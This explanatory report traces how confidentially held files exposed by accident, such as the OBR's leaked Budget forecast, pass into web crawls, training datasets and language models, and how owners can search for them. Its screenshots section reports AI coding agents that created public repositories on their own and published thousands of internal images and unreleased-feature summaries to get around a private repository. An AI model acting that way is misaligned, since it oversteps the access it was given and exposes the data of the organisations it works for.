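# Confidential documents made public by accident, in web crawls and in the models trained on them

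## How an exposed file can reach a language model

Accidental publication means making a document public unintentionally, through a wrong server setting, a premature upload or a leak. The damage used to depend mostly on who found the file before its owner took it down. Now web crawlers, programs that automatically fetch web pages and follow their links, may also copy the file into large stored collections of pages. Companies that build language models (the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) take much of their training text from these collections. A confidential file that was publicly accessible for a week may therefore remain in a dataset long after its owner deleted it, and in some cases a chatbot can repeat parts of it.

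Whether an exposed file reaches a language model depends on decisions by several people and companies, most of whom never learn that the file existed. Anyone who wants to know what happened to a particular document has to trace it through each stage in turn.

### Embargoed, leaked and misconfigured documents

An embargoed document, such as a company's quarterly results or a government forecast, is secret until a set date. A leaked document is one that somebody released without permission, such as a board paper that an employee passes to a website. A misconfigured document is one that its keeper left open by mistake. For example, *Tigerfish Exposed Police Transcripts in a Public S3 Bucket* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the transcription vendor Tigerfish had left police interview transcripts and body-camera footage in a publicly accessible storage bucket, a folder on Amazon's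 cloud service.

The labels can overlap, because "embargoed" describes when secrecy ends, while "leaked" and "misconfigured" describe how a document got out. In November 2025, an embargoed report by the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which publishes the official forecasts accompanying the government's Budget, got out through a misconfigured website. Grey's BBC article *How the OBR's 'worst failure' unfolded* reports that the OBR meant to publish after the Chancellor's Budget speech, and that its web developer uploaded the file in advance to what everyone involved thought was a private area. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security agency, later examined the server logs. Its report *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026) puts the first full download at 11:35, about two hours before the Chancellor finished speaking at 13:38.

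Seeing a document two hours early matters a great deal to a bond trader, but an embargo of hours expires long before anyone can question a language model trained on the document. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes the best-known archive of crawled pages, took from 7 to 25 July 2026 to collect its July crawl alone, and developers must then prepare a dataset, train the model and test it. The exception is retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches documents as it answers. A chatbot with web search could in principle have quoted the OBR's forecasts within minutes of the upload, without being trained on them.

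Medical records are at the other extreme. HHS's *Health information of deceased individuals* explains that the US health privacy rule protects identifiable health information for 50 years after the patient's death. If a thirty-year-old patient lives to eighty, their record is protected for a century, during which many models could be trained. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case of a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned web images used to train several well-known image generators.

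The period of secrecy for a leaked document depends entirely on its contents. Somebody wants people to read a leaked document, so copies tend to multiply, whereas a misconfigured file may exist as a single copy at an obscure address, with an owner who doesn't know it is open. The number of copies matters later, when a model learns from the text.

### From website to product

Hong and colleagues, who studied the image dataset CommonPool, describe a path from website to web archive to dataset to model. Text follows much the same path.

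The uploader puts the file on a website. The site host maintains the site, decides how people can reach its contents and sets the terms for automated collection. Hong and colleagues distinguish both from the data subject, the person the information is about, who may have the most to lose and may not know about the upload.

A web archiver then crawls many sites and stores the results. An archived copy remains when the site host deletes the original. Common Crawl's November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content, and anyone may download it. Developers also run their own crawlers, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) describes Common Crawl as the one resource that "remains central to most AI training efforts".

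A raw web archive is full of navigation menus, spam and duplicates, so dataset curators select and clean part of it for training. Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) found that AI builders choose among various filtered versions of Common Crawl, and that the filters behind popular versions were simplistic, often aimed at removing pornography or boilerplate such as the names of menu items. A well-written confidential report contains neither, so it would probably pass such a filter.

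Curators long worked mainly with ordinary web pages. That would have spared many confidential documents, since contracts, reports and case files usually circulate as PDFs. It no longer does. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, writing from the Common Crawl Foundation, calls PDFs a "first-class source" of training text and cites one collection, FinePDFs, with about 3 trillion tokens in 475 million documents. (A token is the unit in which a model reads text: a short word, or a piece of a longer one.)

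A dataset distributor then hosts the finished collection for others to download. Hugging Face hosts CommonPool, and people had downloaded it and its related datasets from the platform 2.2 million times when Hong and colleagues wrote. Control over copies largely ends once they are distributed, because correcting the hosted version does not change the copies people have already downloaded.

The model developer combines such datasets, usually filters them again, and trains a model on the result. A deployer then puts the model into a product, and may add web search or a filter that blocks certain outputs. One company can hold several of these roles; the large AI laboratories crawl, curate, train and deploy. Where the roles are separate, each party can say that another should have stopped the file. When the person with the medical records asked for them to be removed, a LAION author answered that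 the hosting website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

### What a model keeps of its training text

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The training program has the model predict the next token in a stretch of text, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. It repeats this across trillions of tokens of filtered text, called the pretraining corpus.

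Most of what a model learns in training is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual structure of a contract or a news report. But a model can also lower its prediction error by storing a particular passage, and nothing in the training procedure prevents this. If the same paragraph appears many times, each encounter moves the parameters in the same direction, until the opening words are enough to make the rest the most probable continuation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, defines this memorisation as the ability to reproduce specific training sequences when given suitable context, and names heavy duplication of a text as a common cause.

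The New York Times drew wide attention to language models repeating their training text when it sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023. According to *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), the newspaper alleged that ChatGPT, given the start of a Times article, would output hundreds of words of the rest with only scattered changes. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that every commercial model tested produced thousands of near-verbatim words from the first Harry Potter novel.

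Such texts are exceptional, and simple arithmetic shows why they must be. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of small models and estimated that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no answer. They mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. If their estimate carries over to a model of that size, its whole capacity is

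3.6 × 8 billion = 28.8 billion bits,

which comes to about 0.002 bits for each token of training text. A model cannot hold more than a tiny fraction of its corpus word for word. What it does hold, it holds very unevenly.

*FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often learn a text's facts and style without memorising its wording, so a chatbot might state the price in a confidential contract but be unable to recite any of its clauses. Output that matches a document does not prove that the model memorised it. Morris and colleagues point out that people can coerce a language model into producing almost any string, and that a model can also reach a correct answer by generalising. For example, a model that has seen thousands of confidentiality clauses can write the standard wording of one it has never seen.

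### Four separate questions

Much confusion about exposed documents comes from treating the following as a single question:

1. Could the public reach the file?
2. Did anyone copy it?
3. Did a developer train a model on it?
4. Can that model reproduce it?

A crawl may miss a reachable file, because every crawl copies only part of the web. If the file is copied, it may still be left out of training, because curators discard much of what archives contain. Even a model trained on the file may be unable to reproduce it. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, and that a model can forget text that appears only early in training.

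The questions also require different evidence, held by different people. The site host's logs, if the host kept them, may show whether the file was reachable and who fetched it. Anyone can search a public archive for a copy, but a failed search is little evidence about other people's crawls, and it is hard to tell how thoroughly one archive covers a site. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change, so the latest crawl alone understates what the organisation holds. It also says it can only estimate the fraction of a site's pages it has captured.

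A stored copy may also be useless because Common Crawl cuts off files above a size limit, which was 1 mebibyte until March 2025 and has been 5 mebibytes since. When Foppiano recreated more than a million PDFs cut at the old limit, one widely used extraction program got no text from 72% of them, and another got none from 97%. Some curators fetch the complete file again from the original site, but if the owner of an accidentally published file has already removed it, the curator has only the truncated copy.

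Outsiders often find it hardest to establish whether a developer trained on the file. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the official documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure requirements and found none that met them all. All 41 were models that anyone can download. For 14 of them, the developers had also released the training data or enough information to reconstruct it, which gives an outsider something to search. The documentation for the other 27 did not go that far. Disclosure scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in six. Meta's report on its first Llama model listed the sources of its training text and their proportions, but the later Llama reports in the audit have no equivalent list. Even when a developer names Common Crawl as a source, Islam and Zaman observe that the name alone does not show which material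 the developer selected or what happened to it afterwards.

Tracing a chatbot's answer back to its source is risky for the same reasons. If a product displays a paragraph from a confidential report, the model may have memorised it, but the product may equally have just retrieved it from a live web page. Even if the model memorised it, the text may have come from a copy on another site that the report's owner has never seen.

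### An invented case

Some of the later calculations use the following invented example. A company drafts a contract with a supplier as a 15-page PDF of about 10,000 tokens. The company links to the PDF by mistake from a public page on its website, and the link stays up for nine days. After removing the link and the file, the company finds the same draft on three other sites.

The invented contract's length is realistic. It averages 667 tokens a page, compared with about 540 in another PDF collection, PDFA, based on Foppiano's totals, but contracts are dense. The company can already answer two of the four questions. The file was reachable for nine days, and at least one party copied it, since it is on the other sites. The company doesn't know anything about training yet.

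Suppose a developer did train on the contract, using the 8-billion-parameter model and the 15 trillion tokens from above. If the model's capacity were divided evenly over its training text, the contract's share would be 10,000 tokens × 0.00192 bits per token, or about 19 bits. At the usual 8 bits per character, that is enough for two letters. If all four copies were in the corpus, their share would be about 77 bits, still fewer than ten letters. A model that could reproduce one of the contract's unusual clauses would have used far more than an even share of its capacity on it, and the number of copies would be among the first things to check.

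## How documents become reachable and which ones crawlers take

The company in the invented example knows that its contract was open for nine days because it can see when somebody added and removed the link. Many owners start with less, perhaps only a call from a journalist who already has the file. They first have to work out how outsiders could reach the file, during what period, and which people and programs fetched it. It helps to establish the route early, because a crawler needs a file's address to fetch it, and only some routes put the address where crawlers will find it.

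### Routes to exposure

The simplest way for a document to become reachable is through a guessable address. Organisations that publish the same report every year tend to name the files to a pattern, so anyone with last year's address can change the date and try it. A correct guess opens the file if no password is required. Crawlers that follow links don't normally guess addresses, so people are more likely than crawlers to find a file that has a guessable address but no links to it.

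Documents also become reachable when they are kept in storage that is public by default, or that somebody has set to public, like Tigerfish's bucket. This mistake has become easier to make with new tools from companies such as Lovable and Replit, which let people with no programming experience build a web application by describing it to an AI model. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the Israeli security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets that people had built with four companies' tools, about 5,000 of them containing sensitive corporate data. WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* gives lower figures for the same research, with 5,000 applications open to anyone who typed in the address and close to 2,000 of those seeming to reveal private data.

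Red Access found the applications with ordinary Google and Bing searches, so the search engines had already indexed them. An unlisted link shared with colleagues protects a document only while the address stays secret, and crawlers can find it once anybody pastes the link into a public page. A sitemap, which lists a site's pages for crawlers, can also expose an address. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, recalls that the names of upcoming iPhones appeared in Apple's public sitemap in 2018, hours before the launch.

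Programmers expose a great deal of confidential information in public code repositories, the shared folders on sites such as GitHub that hold a program and its history. According to OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), the security firm GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in public code changes on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. A repository keeps its earlier versions, so a file deleted from the current version remains in the history. SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* reports that the security firm Wiz found verified secrets from many of the largest AI companies when it searched the full histories and even deleted copies of repositories.

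Published software packages can contain confidential files too. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accidentally included an internal debugging file in a routine update of its programming tool Claude Code. The update went to the public registry from which developers download software, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

### Screenshots posted by AI agents

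In September 2026 the security company Glow reported in *PixelLeak* that AI agents had posted more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on public GitHub pages. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by running commands themselves, and no person had chosen to publish the images. Corvin (2026) puts the number of organisations at 343, all tech firms.

The developers had asked their agents to change how a program looked and to attach before-and-after screenshots for colleagues to review. GitHub lets people attach images through its website, but the agents worked through a command line that had no equivalent. Images stored in the company's private repository wouldn't display, because GitHub fetches images anonymously and anonymous requests can't open private files. The agents therefore put the images in a public repository and linked to them. Glow reproduced the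 behaviour with a Minesweeper game and an agent running Claude Opus 5. In its written reasoning, the agent noted that the game's repository was private, then treated creating a public one as the only way to let reviewers see the pictures.

In 93% of the cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, where a company auditing its official GitHub account wouldn't find them. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the images included a utility company's billing records, and they were still public when Glow contacted the manufacturer. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents were routinely using the workaround within a week. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

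Glow sells security products, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but anyone with a GitHub account can check the mechanism. For language models, the written summaries may matter more than the screenshots, because a crawler that collects text can take a summary directly, while a screenshot needs text recognition before a text model can learn from it.

### The OBR's forecast

The OBR ran its website on WordPress and used an add-on called Download Monitor to handle files. By default, Download Monitor hides a file's real address and passes every request through its own checks, including any limit on the release time. The OBR had switched on an option called "Redirect to file", which lets readers view a PDF in their browser by sending them straight to the real address. The add-on's documentation warned that this option "will expose the actual file URL". The option also required an upload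 folder that anyone could read. The NCSC could not establish when somebody had made the change, but thought it had probably been in place for quite some time.

The address of the OBR's report was easy to predict. The previous autumn's file name contained "Oct_2024" and the new one contained "November_2025" (BBC, 2025). BBC journalists guessed the address themselves on the day. OBR staff knew that outsiders could work it out, but according to the first official review (quoted in The Stack's *OBR budget leak blamed on Wordpress*), they assumed that WordPress would refuse access. WordPress does hide scheduled pages behind a login, but the direct link bypassed the login.

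Someone began trying the file's web address at 15:22 on 25 November, the day before the Budget. Before the file went up, the server refused 534 requests from ten IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections). Of these requests, 520 came from four IP addresses at a single internet provider and carried the same unusual user agent, the line of text with which a program identifies itself to a server. These 520 requests arrived every 60 to 90 seconds, with two pauses of several hours, and the NCSC judged it highly likely that a program was sending them. At 11:35:17 on 26 November, minutes after the web developer started uploading, one of the four IP addresses downloaded the whole file. Reuters published the first figures at 11:41, when the server had logged only 13 downloads.

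Staff began trying to take the file down at 11:53, but traffic had overloaded the site. They switched on password protection at 12:00, which didn't stop the downloads. At 12:07 the developer renamed the file and the OBR's own server stopped supplying it, though downloads continued until 16:16.

The later copies came from Cloudflare, a content delivery service. Its servers around the world each keep a temporary copy of a file, so most readers never contact the original server. The OBR's contract was with its web host, which used Cloudflare. Staff tried twice to clear the stored copies through the host's control panel, but the NCSC explains that this would not have cleared Cloudflare's worldwide cache. A direct Cloudflare customer could have cleared it from Cloudflare's panel.

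The same arrangement led to an undercount in the first review, which had to report within days and did not have the delivery service's logs. That review counted 43 successful requests from 32 IP addresses, according to MNI's *OBR report into early EFO release* (2025). With the additional logs, the NCSC found at least 24,701 downloads.

| | First review, December 2025 | NCSC, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
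| Earliest attempt | 05:16 on 26 November | 15:22 on 25 November |
| Failed requests before the upload | 44 | 534 |
| Successful requests up to 12:07 | 43 | 20,547 full and 2,125 partial |
| Last success before the OBR restored the file | 12:07 | 16:16 |
| Early requests for the March 2025 forecast | 1 | 16 |

The first review counted about one in every 527 of the successful requests made up to 12:07. Origin-server logs alone will undercount requests whenever a delivery service sits in front of the site, and the undercount will be worst for popular files, because the service handles repeated requests itself. The first review's start and end times were also wrong. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on the day that review came out, according to the OBR's annual report. The known total was still 43 at the time. OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication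 error* (2026) describes interim arrangements that use GOV.UK, the central government website, which the NCSC had recommended for market-sensitive documents.

Very few of the downloaders were crawlers. By the end of the Chancellor's speech, the logs had recorded 22,347 full downloads, of which the NCSC attributed 984 to automated services (link previews, search engines and archives). Named messaging and social media applications, such as WhatsApp and Mastodon, made 809 requests in the same period, so most of the 984 were probably previews. The first review found that the file had appeared on the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages, at 12:07.

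Common Crawl's main crawl can't have taken the early copy. Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) and *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) date consecutive crawls to 6–19 November and 4–17 December. The official version was available by December, so finding the forecast in that month's archive wouldn't show that the leaked copy had been crawled.

### Anthropic's unpublished files

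Much less is known about Anthropic's March 2026 exposure, which was separate from the Claude Code leak. The company kept the drafts, images and documents for its website in a content management system, the software for preparing and publishing pages. According to Nolan, everything uploaded to the system's file store was public unless someone marked it private, which no one had done for some of the drafts. Anyone with the technical knowledge could get a list of the system's files without logging in.

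At Fortune's request, Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, examined the store and found close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published on its news or research pages. Many were discarded banners and logos. Some were drafts describing an unreleased model as the company's most capable yet, and others described a private retreat for chief executives. Anthropic closed the store on 26 March, after Fortune alerted it. The company blamed human error in configuring the system and said the files did not involve customer data or its core infrastructure.

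Nolan doesn't say when the files in Anthropic's store became publicly accessible and doesn't mention crawlers. Common Crawl ran its March crawl from the 5th to the 17th (Common Crawl, 2026) and its next from 10 to 23 April (Common Crawl, *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The April crawl was too late to fetch the files. The March crawl, or an earlier one, could have fetched them if they were already accessible and the crawler had their addresses. It probably lacked most of the addresses, because listing them took a deliberate query that a link-following crawler doesn't make. But several files had ordinary browser addresses, so a single link from a public page could have been enough for the crawler to find them.

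### How Common Crawl chooses addresses

Common Crawl keeps a database of web addresses and draws a list from it for each crawl. Its engineer Sebastian Nagel told Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, that the addresses come from links on public pages and from sitemaps. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its crawler, CCBot, may follow links from other sites to pages that their owners never linked to.

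The database can't hold every address on a large site, so Common Crawl limits how many it keeps for each domain (a site's registered name). The limit depends on the domain's harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate it from the rest of the web. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the formula for a domain *v*:

H(v) = sum of 1/d(v,u) over every other domain u,

where d(v,u) is the number of links on the shortest route between them. Routes here run along links towards *v*, and a domain with no route to *v* adds nothing.

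Suppose three blogs link to a newspaper, the newspaper links to a manufacturer, and one of the blogs also links to a bakery. The newspaper is one step from each blog, so it scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The manufacturer is one step from the newspaper and two steps from each blog, so it scores 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ = 2.5. The bakery is one step from its blog, which nothing links to, so the bakery scores 1. The manufacturer and the bakery each have one incoming link, but Common Crawl would keep more of the manufacturer's addresses.

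Answering Thrush (2022) in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, Nagel described how the crawler chooses which addresses in its database to fetch. Each address has a score based on its ranking. The crawler adds a little for every day since it last fetched the page, and more if it has never fetched it. It subtracts a little for every day since it last saw a link to the address, and a set amount if the page was missing last time. It then discards addresses with low scores, sorts the rest, and takes them from the top until it reaches the limit for each site. Addresses that the crawler hasn't come across for 13 months are removed from the database.

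A newly linked confidential file therefore gets a bonus for being new, but it still competes with every other page on its site. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the month's crawl captured 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains. That is an average of about 65 pages per domain, though well-connected domains are allowed many more. The crawler also clearly favours HTML, the format of ordinary web pages, over other types of document, as Nagel told Hamilton in *List of 1,000 websites* (2022).

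### What robots.txt and the size limit keep out

Before CCBot fetches pages from a site, it reads the site's robots.txt file, where the owner tells crawlers which pages not to fetch. Two lines are enough to keep it away, one naming CCBot and one disallowing the whole site. Skrenta (2025) writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that the crawler obeys these instructions and does not log in to sites or try to get round access restrictions. A working password prompt would therefore have kept any of these files out of the archive.

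A robots.txt file is a poor way to protect a confidential document. Crawlers don't have to obey it, and because the file is public, an entry that names a secret folder reveals the folder's location. The file also has to be in place before the crawler arrives. Even when Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys the file, Common Crawl may keep the blocked page's address in a database that outsiders can't see.

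If CCBot fetches a file, the archive keeps only what fits within the size limit. Vaughan (2025), in *March 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, reports that raising the limit from 1 to 5 mebibytes cut the share of truncated PDFs from 25.7% to 6.8%, and of truncated HTML pages from 2.2% to 0.04%. Truncation particularly damages PDFs because the table software uses to locate each part of the document usually comes at the end. The old limit kept some confidential files from being archived in full, and the new limit will do so for fewer. A 15-page contract exported from a word processor would normally fit under either limit, while a scan of the same pages might exceed both.

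A PDF that a crawler captured in full can still be missing from the text that curators use. According to *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (2024), the WARC files in each archive hold the full request and response for every successful fetch, but the ready-made text files, known as WET files, cover only HTML. A curator who works from WET files would never see a contract posted as a PDF, although the WARC files may hold its full text.

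### An hour, nine days and two months

A crawler is unlikely to collect an unlinked file that is open to the public for only an hour, because it has no address for the file. Even with the address, the crawler would probably try it at the wrong time. A 14-day crawl lasts 336 hours, so a crawler that fetches each listed page once, at a random moment, has a 1 in 336 chance of fetching the file during a particular hour of the crawl. If the file is open only between crawls, the crawler cannot collect it.

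A link that lasts for days is more exposed, but a main crawl can still miss it. According to Nagel, new addresses enter the database from the previous main crawl, a small side crawl just before the next one, and sitemaps. The crawler draws up its list before it starts fetching, so it normally can't fetch a link it finds during a main crawl until the next one. The November and December 2025 crawls were 14 full days apart, so the invented contract's link, which lasted nine days, could not have been up during both. The crawler could have fetched the contract only if the side crawl or a sitemap had supplied its link.

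Suppose the link went up on 1 December 2025 and came down at the end of 9 December. If the side crawl found it shortly before the main crawl began on the 4th, the main crawl had six of its 14 days to fetch the file. If every day was equally likely, the chance was 6/14, or about 43%. The real chance was lower, perhaps much lower, because the side crawl might not have visited the right page and the address might not have been added to the list. Common Crawl's notes from 2018 and 2019 describe a side crawl that went up to six links deep from the home pages of the 60 million highest-ranked hosts and domains. It could have reached a page near the front of a well-known site, but might not have reached an old page on an obscure one.

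A link that stays up for two months would span two main crawls on the same schedule, so the crawler could find the address in the first and fetch the file in the second. The crawler may therefore be more likely to fetch the three copies of the contract on other sites than the original, because they are still up and the company doesn't control the links to them.

These estimates apply only to Common Crawl and rest on its engineer's descriptions from 2022 and 2023. The large AI companies that run their own crawlers publish the crawlers' names, but not a searchable index of what they fetched or comparable detail about how they choose pages. For those crawlers, the best evidence is usually the site owner's logs.

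### Reconstructing an exposure

The owner should save the logs first because hosts delete them on a schedule. The NCSC couldn't check whether anyone had early access to the OBR's forecasts before March 2025 because logs more than 12 months old were unavailable. The owner should ask for records from every company that handled requests for the file: the web host, the storage provider and any delivery service. An owner who has no contract with the delivery service has to ask through the host, as the OBR did. Some storage services record access only if the customer has switched logging on, so there may be no logs to save.

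The owner can then work out how long the file was exposed. The exposure began when an outsider could first have fetched the file, which may be the day it was uploaded or the day somebody changed a setting, and ended with the last successful delivery from any server. In the OBR's case, using the time the file was renamed as the end would have been wrong by more than four hours. Records of failed requests are also worth keeping, because they show who already had the address.

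The file's owner can then list the user agents that received it, with times and IP addresses. In the log, a code of 200 means the server sent the whole file, and 206 means it sent part. Servers don't verify user agents, so any program can identify itself as CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. To check, the owner can compare the IP address with the ranges Common Crawl publishes, and can also look up the name registered to the address and confirm that it leads back to the same address. A match shows that the crawler fetched the file, but doesn't show whether anyone trained a model on it.

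The last step is to look up the address in Common Crawl's index. Hugging Face hosts a copy with columns for the address, the time and status of the fetch, and the record's position within a WARC file. The owner can use the position to retrieve the stored bytes and check whether the document is complete. The search should start with the first crawl after the window opened and continue past the window's end, because the index also records failed fetches. A "not found" result from a later crawl shows that the crawler had the address, even if it arrived too late to capture the document. An empty result doesn't prove that the archive lacks the document, because the index doesn't list everything the archive stores. Common Crawl limits how fast anyone can query its index server and may block heavy users for a day, so an owner with thousands of addresses, as Anthropic had, would do better to query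 the bulk version of the index.

For the invented contract there are four addresses to look up, and the company's own logs cover only one of them.

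## Searching training datasets for confidential material

A document listed in Common Crawl's index may not be in a training dataset, because curators discard much of an archive before training. To check, the document's owner has to search the dataset itself, if its developer has published it. This search is easiest for owners who know the exact wording of their document. Measuring how much confidential material a dataset holds is much harder, so auditors have mostly searched for things that a program can recognise, such as passwords and faces.

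### From archive to corpus

The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, is one of the few developers that publish every step from web archive to training corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus for its Olmo 3 models, mostly from 104 Common Crawl archives dating from 2013 to 2024.

The first step was text extraction, which strips out a web page's code and keeps the readable text. Filters then discarded pages that had blocked addresses, were too short or too long, contained too many symbols or too much repetition, or weren't in English. The length limits alone removed 40% of the documents. Most of the remaining documents were copies of one another, so the team removed duplicates in three rounds.

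| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from the archives | 252.6 billion |
| After the filters | 38.7 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

Only 3.8% of the documents remained, but a well-written English document within the length limits was more likely than average to remain, because removing duplicates normally leaves one copy of each text.

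A search by web address finds a document only if the dataset kept the copy from that address. When several texts were identical, the Olmo team kept one arbitrarily. If all four copies of the invented contract had reached that step with identical text, there would have been only a one in four chance that the team kept the copy from the company's own address.

For near-copies, the team broke each document into short overlapping sequences of tokens and compared the sets:

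similarity = sequences in both documents ÷ different sequences in either document.

The team aimed to catch pairs of documents with a similarity of at least 0.8. The final check compared sequences of three tokens. A 10,000-token contract has 9,998 of these if none repeats. Adding a 200-token header to a copy adds 200 sequences, so the two documents share 9,998 of 10,198. Their similarity is 0.98, and the second counts as a near-copy. A page with only the first 5,000 tokens of the contract has a similarity of 0.50 and counts as a separate document.

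In each group of near-copies, the team kept only the version that Common Crawl had fetched most recently. If an owner took a document down quickly, the surviving version may therefore have come from someone else's site. Several versions can also survive, because the team split the corpus into 32 parts and looked for near-copies only within each part. If documents were assigned to parts at random, four near-copies had an 82% chance of all landing in different parts and never being compared.

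The last round removed passages of at least 500 bytes (about 80 words) that were repeated within a part of the corpus, so a document in the corpus may be missing some of its paragraphs.

The team then scored the remaining pages for quality, dropped the lowest 40% within each topic, and repeated the best pages up to seven times. A polished confidential report could therefore have been used in training seven times, even if the earlier rounds had removed all its duplicates.

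The institute collected PDFs separately, using its own crawler, which started from academic sites such as universities and paper repositories. It gathered 238 million PDFs, of which 108 million remained after conversion, deduplication and filtering. One filter used language models to look for personal information and removed 4.9% of the PDFs it examined. Another dropped documents that were more than 30% tables, which would have excluded many payment ledgers but few contracts. The invented contract might never have reached these filters, since a crawler that starts from academic sites is unlikely to reach a manufacturer's website.

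### Looking for a known document

Many datasets record the URL each text came from, so the quickest way to look for a confidential document is to search for its URL. This search misses copies on other sites, including any that deduplication kept in place of the original.

A matching address doesn't guarantee that the content is still available. The curators of CommonPool distribute a table of image addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. When Hong and colleagues downloaded a sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, although all of them had worked when the curators built the dataset two years earlier. People who downloaded CommonPool at different times therefore have different sets of images.

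Searching for a document's wording finds copies at any address. Reading through trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long, so researchers build an n-gram index, which lets a program look up any sequence of words or tokens directly. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index based on a suffix array, a list of every position in a text, sorted by the words that start there. For the text "the price is the price agreed", the sorted list is:

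1. agreed
2. is the price agreed
3. price agreed
4. price is the price agreed
5. the price agreed
6. the price is the price agreed

Both occurrences of "the price" are now next to each other. A program finds them much as a person finds a word in a printed dictionary. It checks the middle of the list, works out which half contains the phrase, and repeats this with that half. Each step halves the list, so searching 6 trillion positions takes only about 43 steps.

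Building such an index takes a lot of storage and computing time. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) indexed the roughly 6 trillion tokens of Dolma 3 in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*. Their index takes up 52 terabytes, and building it took about 60,000 to 70,000 CPU hours, or about three weeks on a machine with 128 processors running continuously.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text by storing only a sample of the sorted list and recalculating the rest during each search. They indexed 46 terabytes, including three Common Crawl archives from early 2025 and two training datasets, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and opened a public search page. A document's owner can check a phrase there without downloading anything. A distinctive phrase that reveals nothing confidential is best, since whoever runs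 a search page can see what people type into it.

The phrase also needs to be long. Barmina and colleagues found that sentences that did not appear in full in the training data still shared sequences of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, and 49 at most. A match of 50 tokens is much stronger evidence, unless the wording is standard. A confidentiality clause, for example, can run to several hundred tokens and appear in thousands of contracts.

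A failed search for one long phrase doesn't settle the matter, because a single character that the extraction program misread is enough to prevent an exact match. It is safer to search for many short pieces. Xu and colleagues did this to find out whether test questions for language models had got into training data. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculated

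share found = pieces that occur in the corpus ÷ all pieces.

They treated a question as "clean" if less than 20% of its text also appeared in the corpus, and as "dirty" if 80% or more did. A document's owner could calculate the same share for it, but standard clauses would raise the share even for a contract that isn't in the corpus.

Some tools start from a model's answer instead of a document. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that traces passages in a model's output back to its training text. The system's code isn't public, so Barmina and colleagues wrote an open version, SimpleTrace. For each token in the answer, SimpleTrace finds the longest sequence starting at that token that occurs in the corpus. It keeps the rarest of these sequences, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents containing each. It then joins overlapping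 sequences if the corpus also contains the joined text. In a test with 360 excerpts from known training documents, SimpleTrace retrieved the source of 357. The other three each occurred in more than ten documents.

Exact matching works badly when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on excerpts of 7 tokens, but on excerpts longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source highly was 30 to 45 percentage points lower. Each new name broke the match into short fragments that many other programs also contained. Replacing the parties' names throughout a contract would cause the same problem, and an exact search would miss a translation or summary altogether.

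### Looking for a type of content

An auditor without a particular document in mind can search for information with a recognisable format, such as email addresses. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) wrote pattern detectors for email addresses, IP addresses and North American phone numbers, and ran them on the 383 billion tokens of the Pile. They estimated how many detections were correct by checking a sample by hand and multiplying the total number of detections by the share of the sample that was correct.

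The detectors produced 1,275,862 hits for phone numbers without a country code, of which about 22%, or an estimated 278,000, were real. One false alarm was 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, which begins with 214, the area code for Dallas. Email addresses are easier to recognise, and the researchers estimated that 12.6 million of 16.4 million hits were real.

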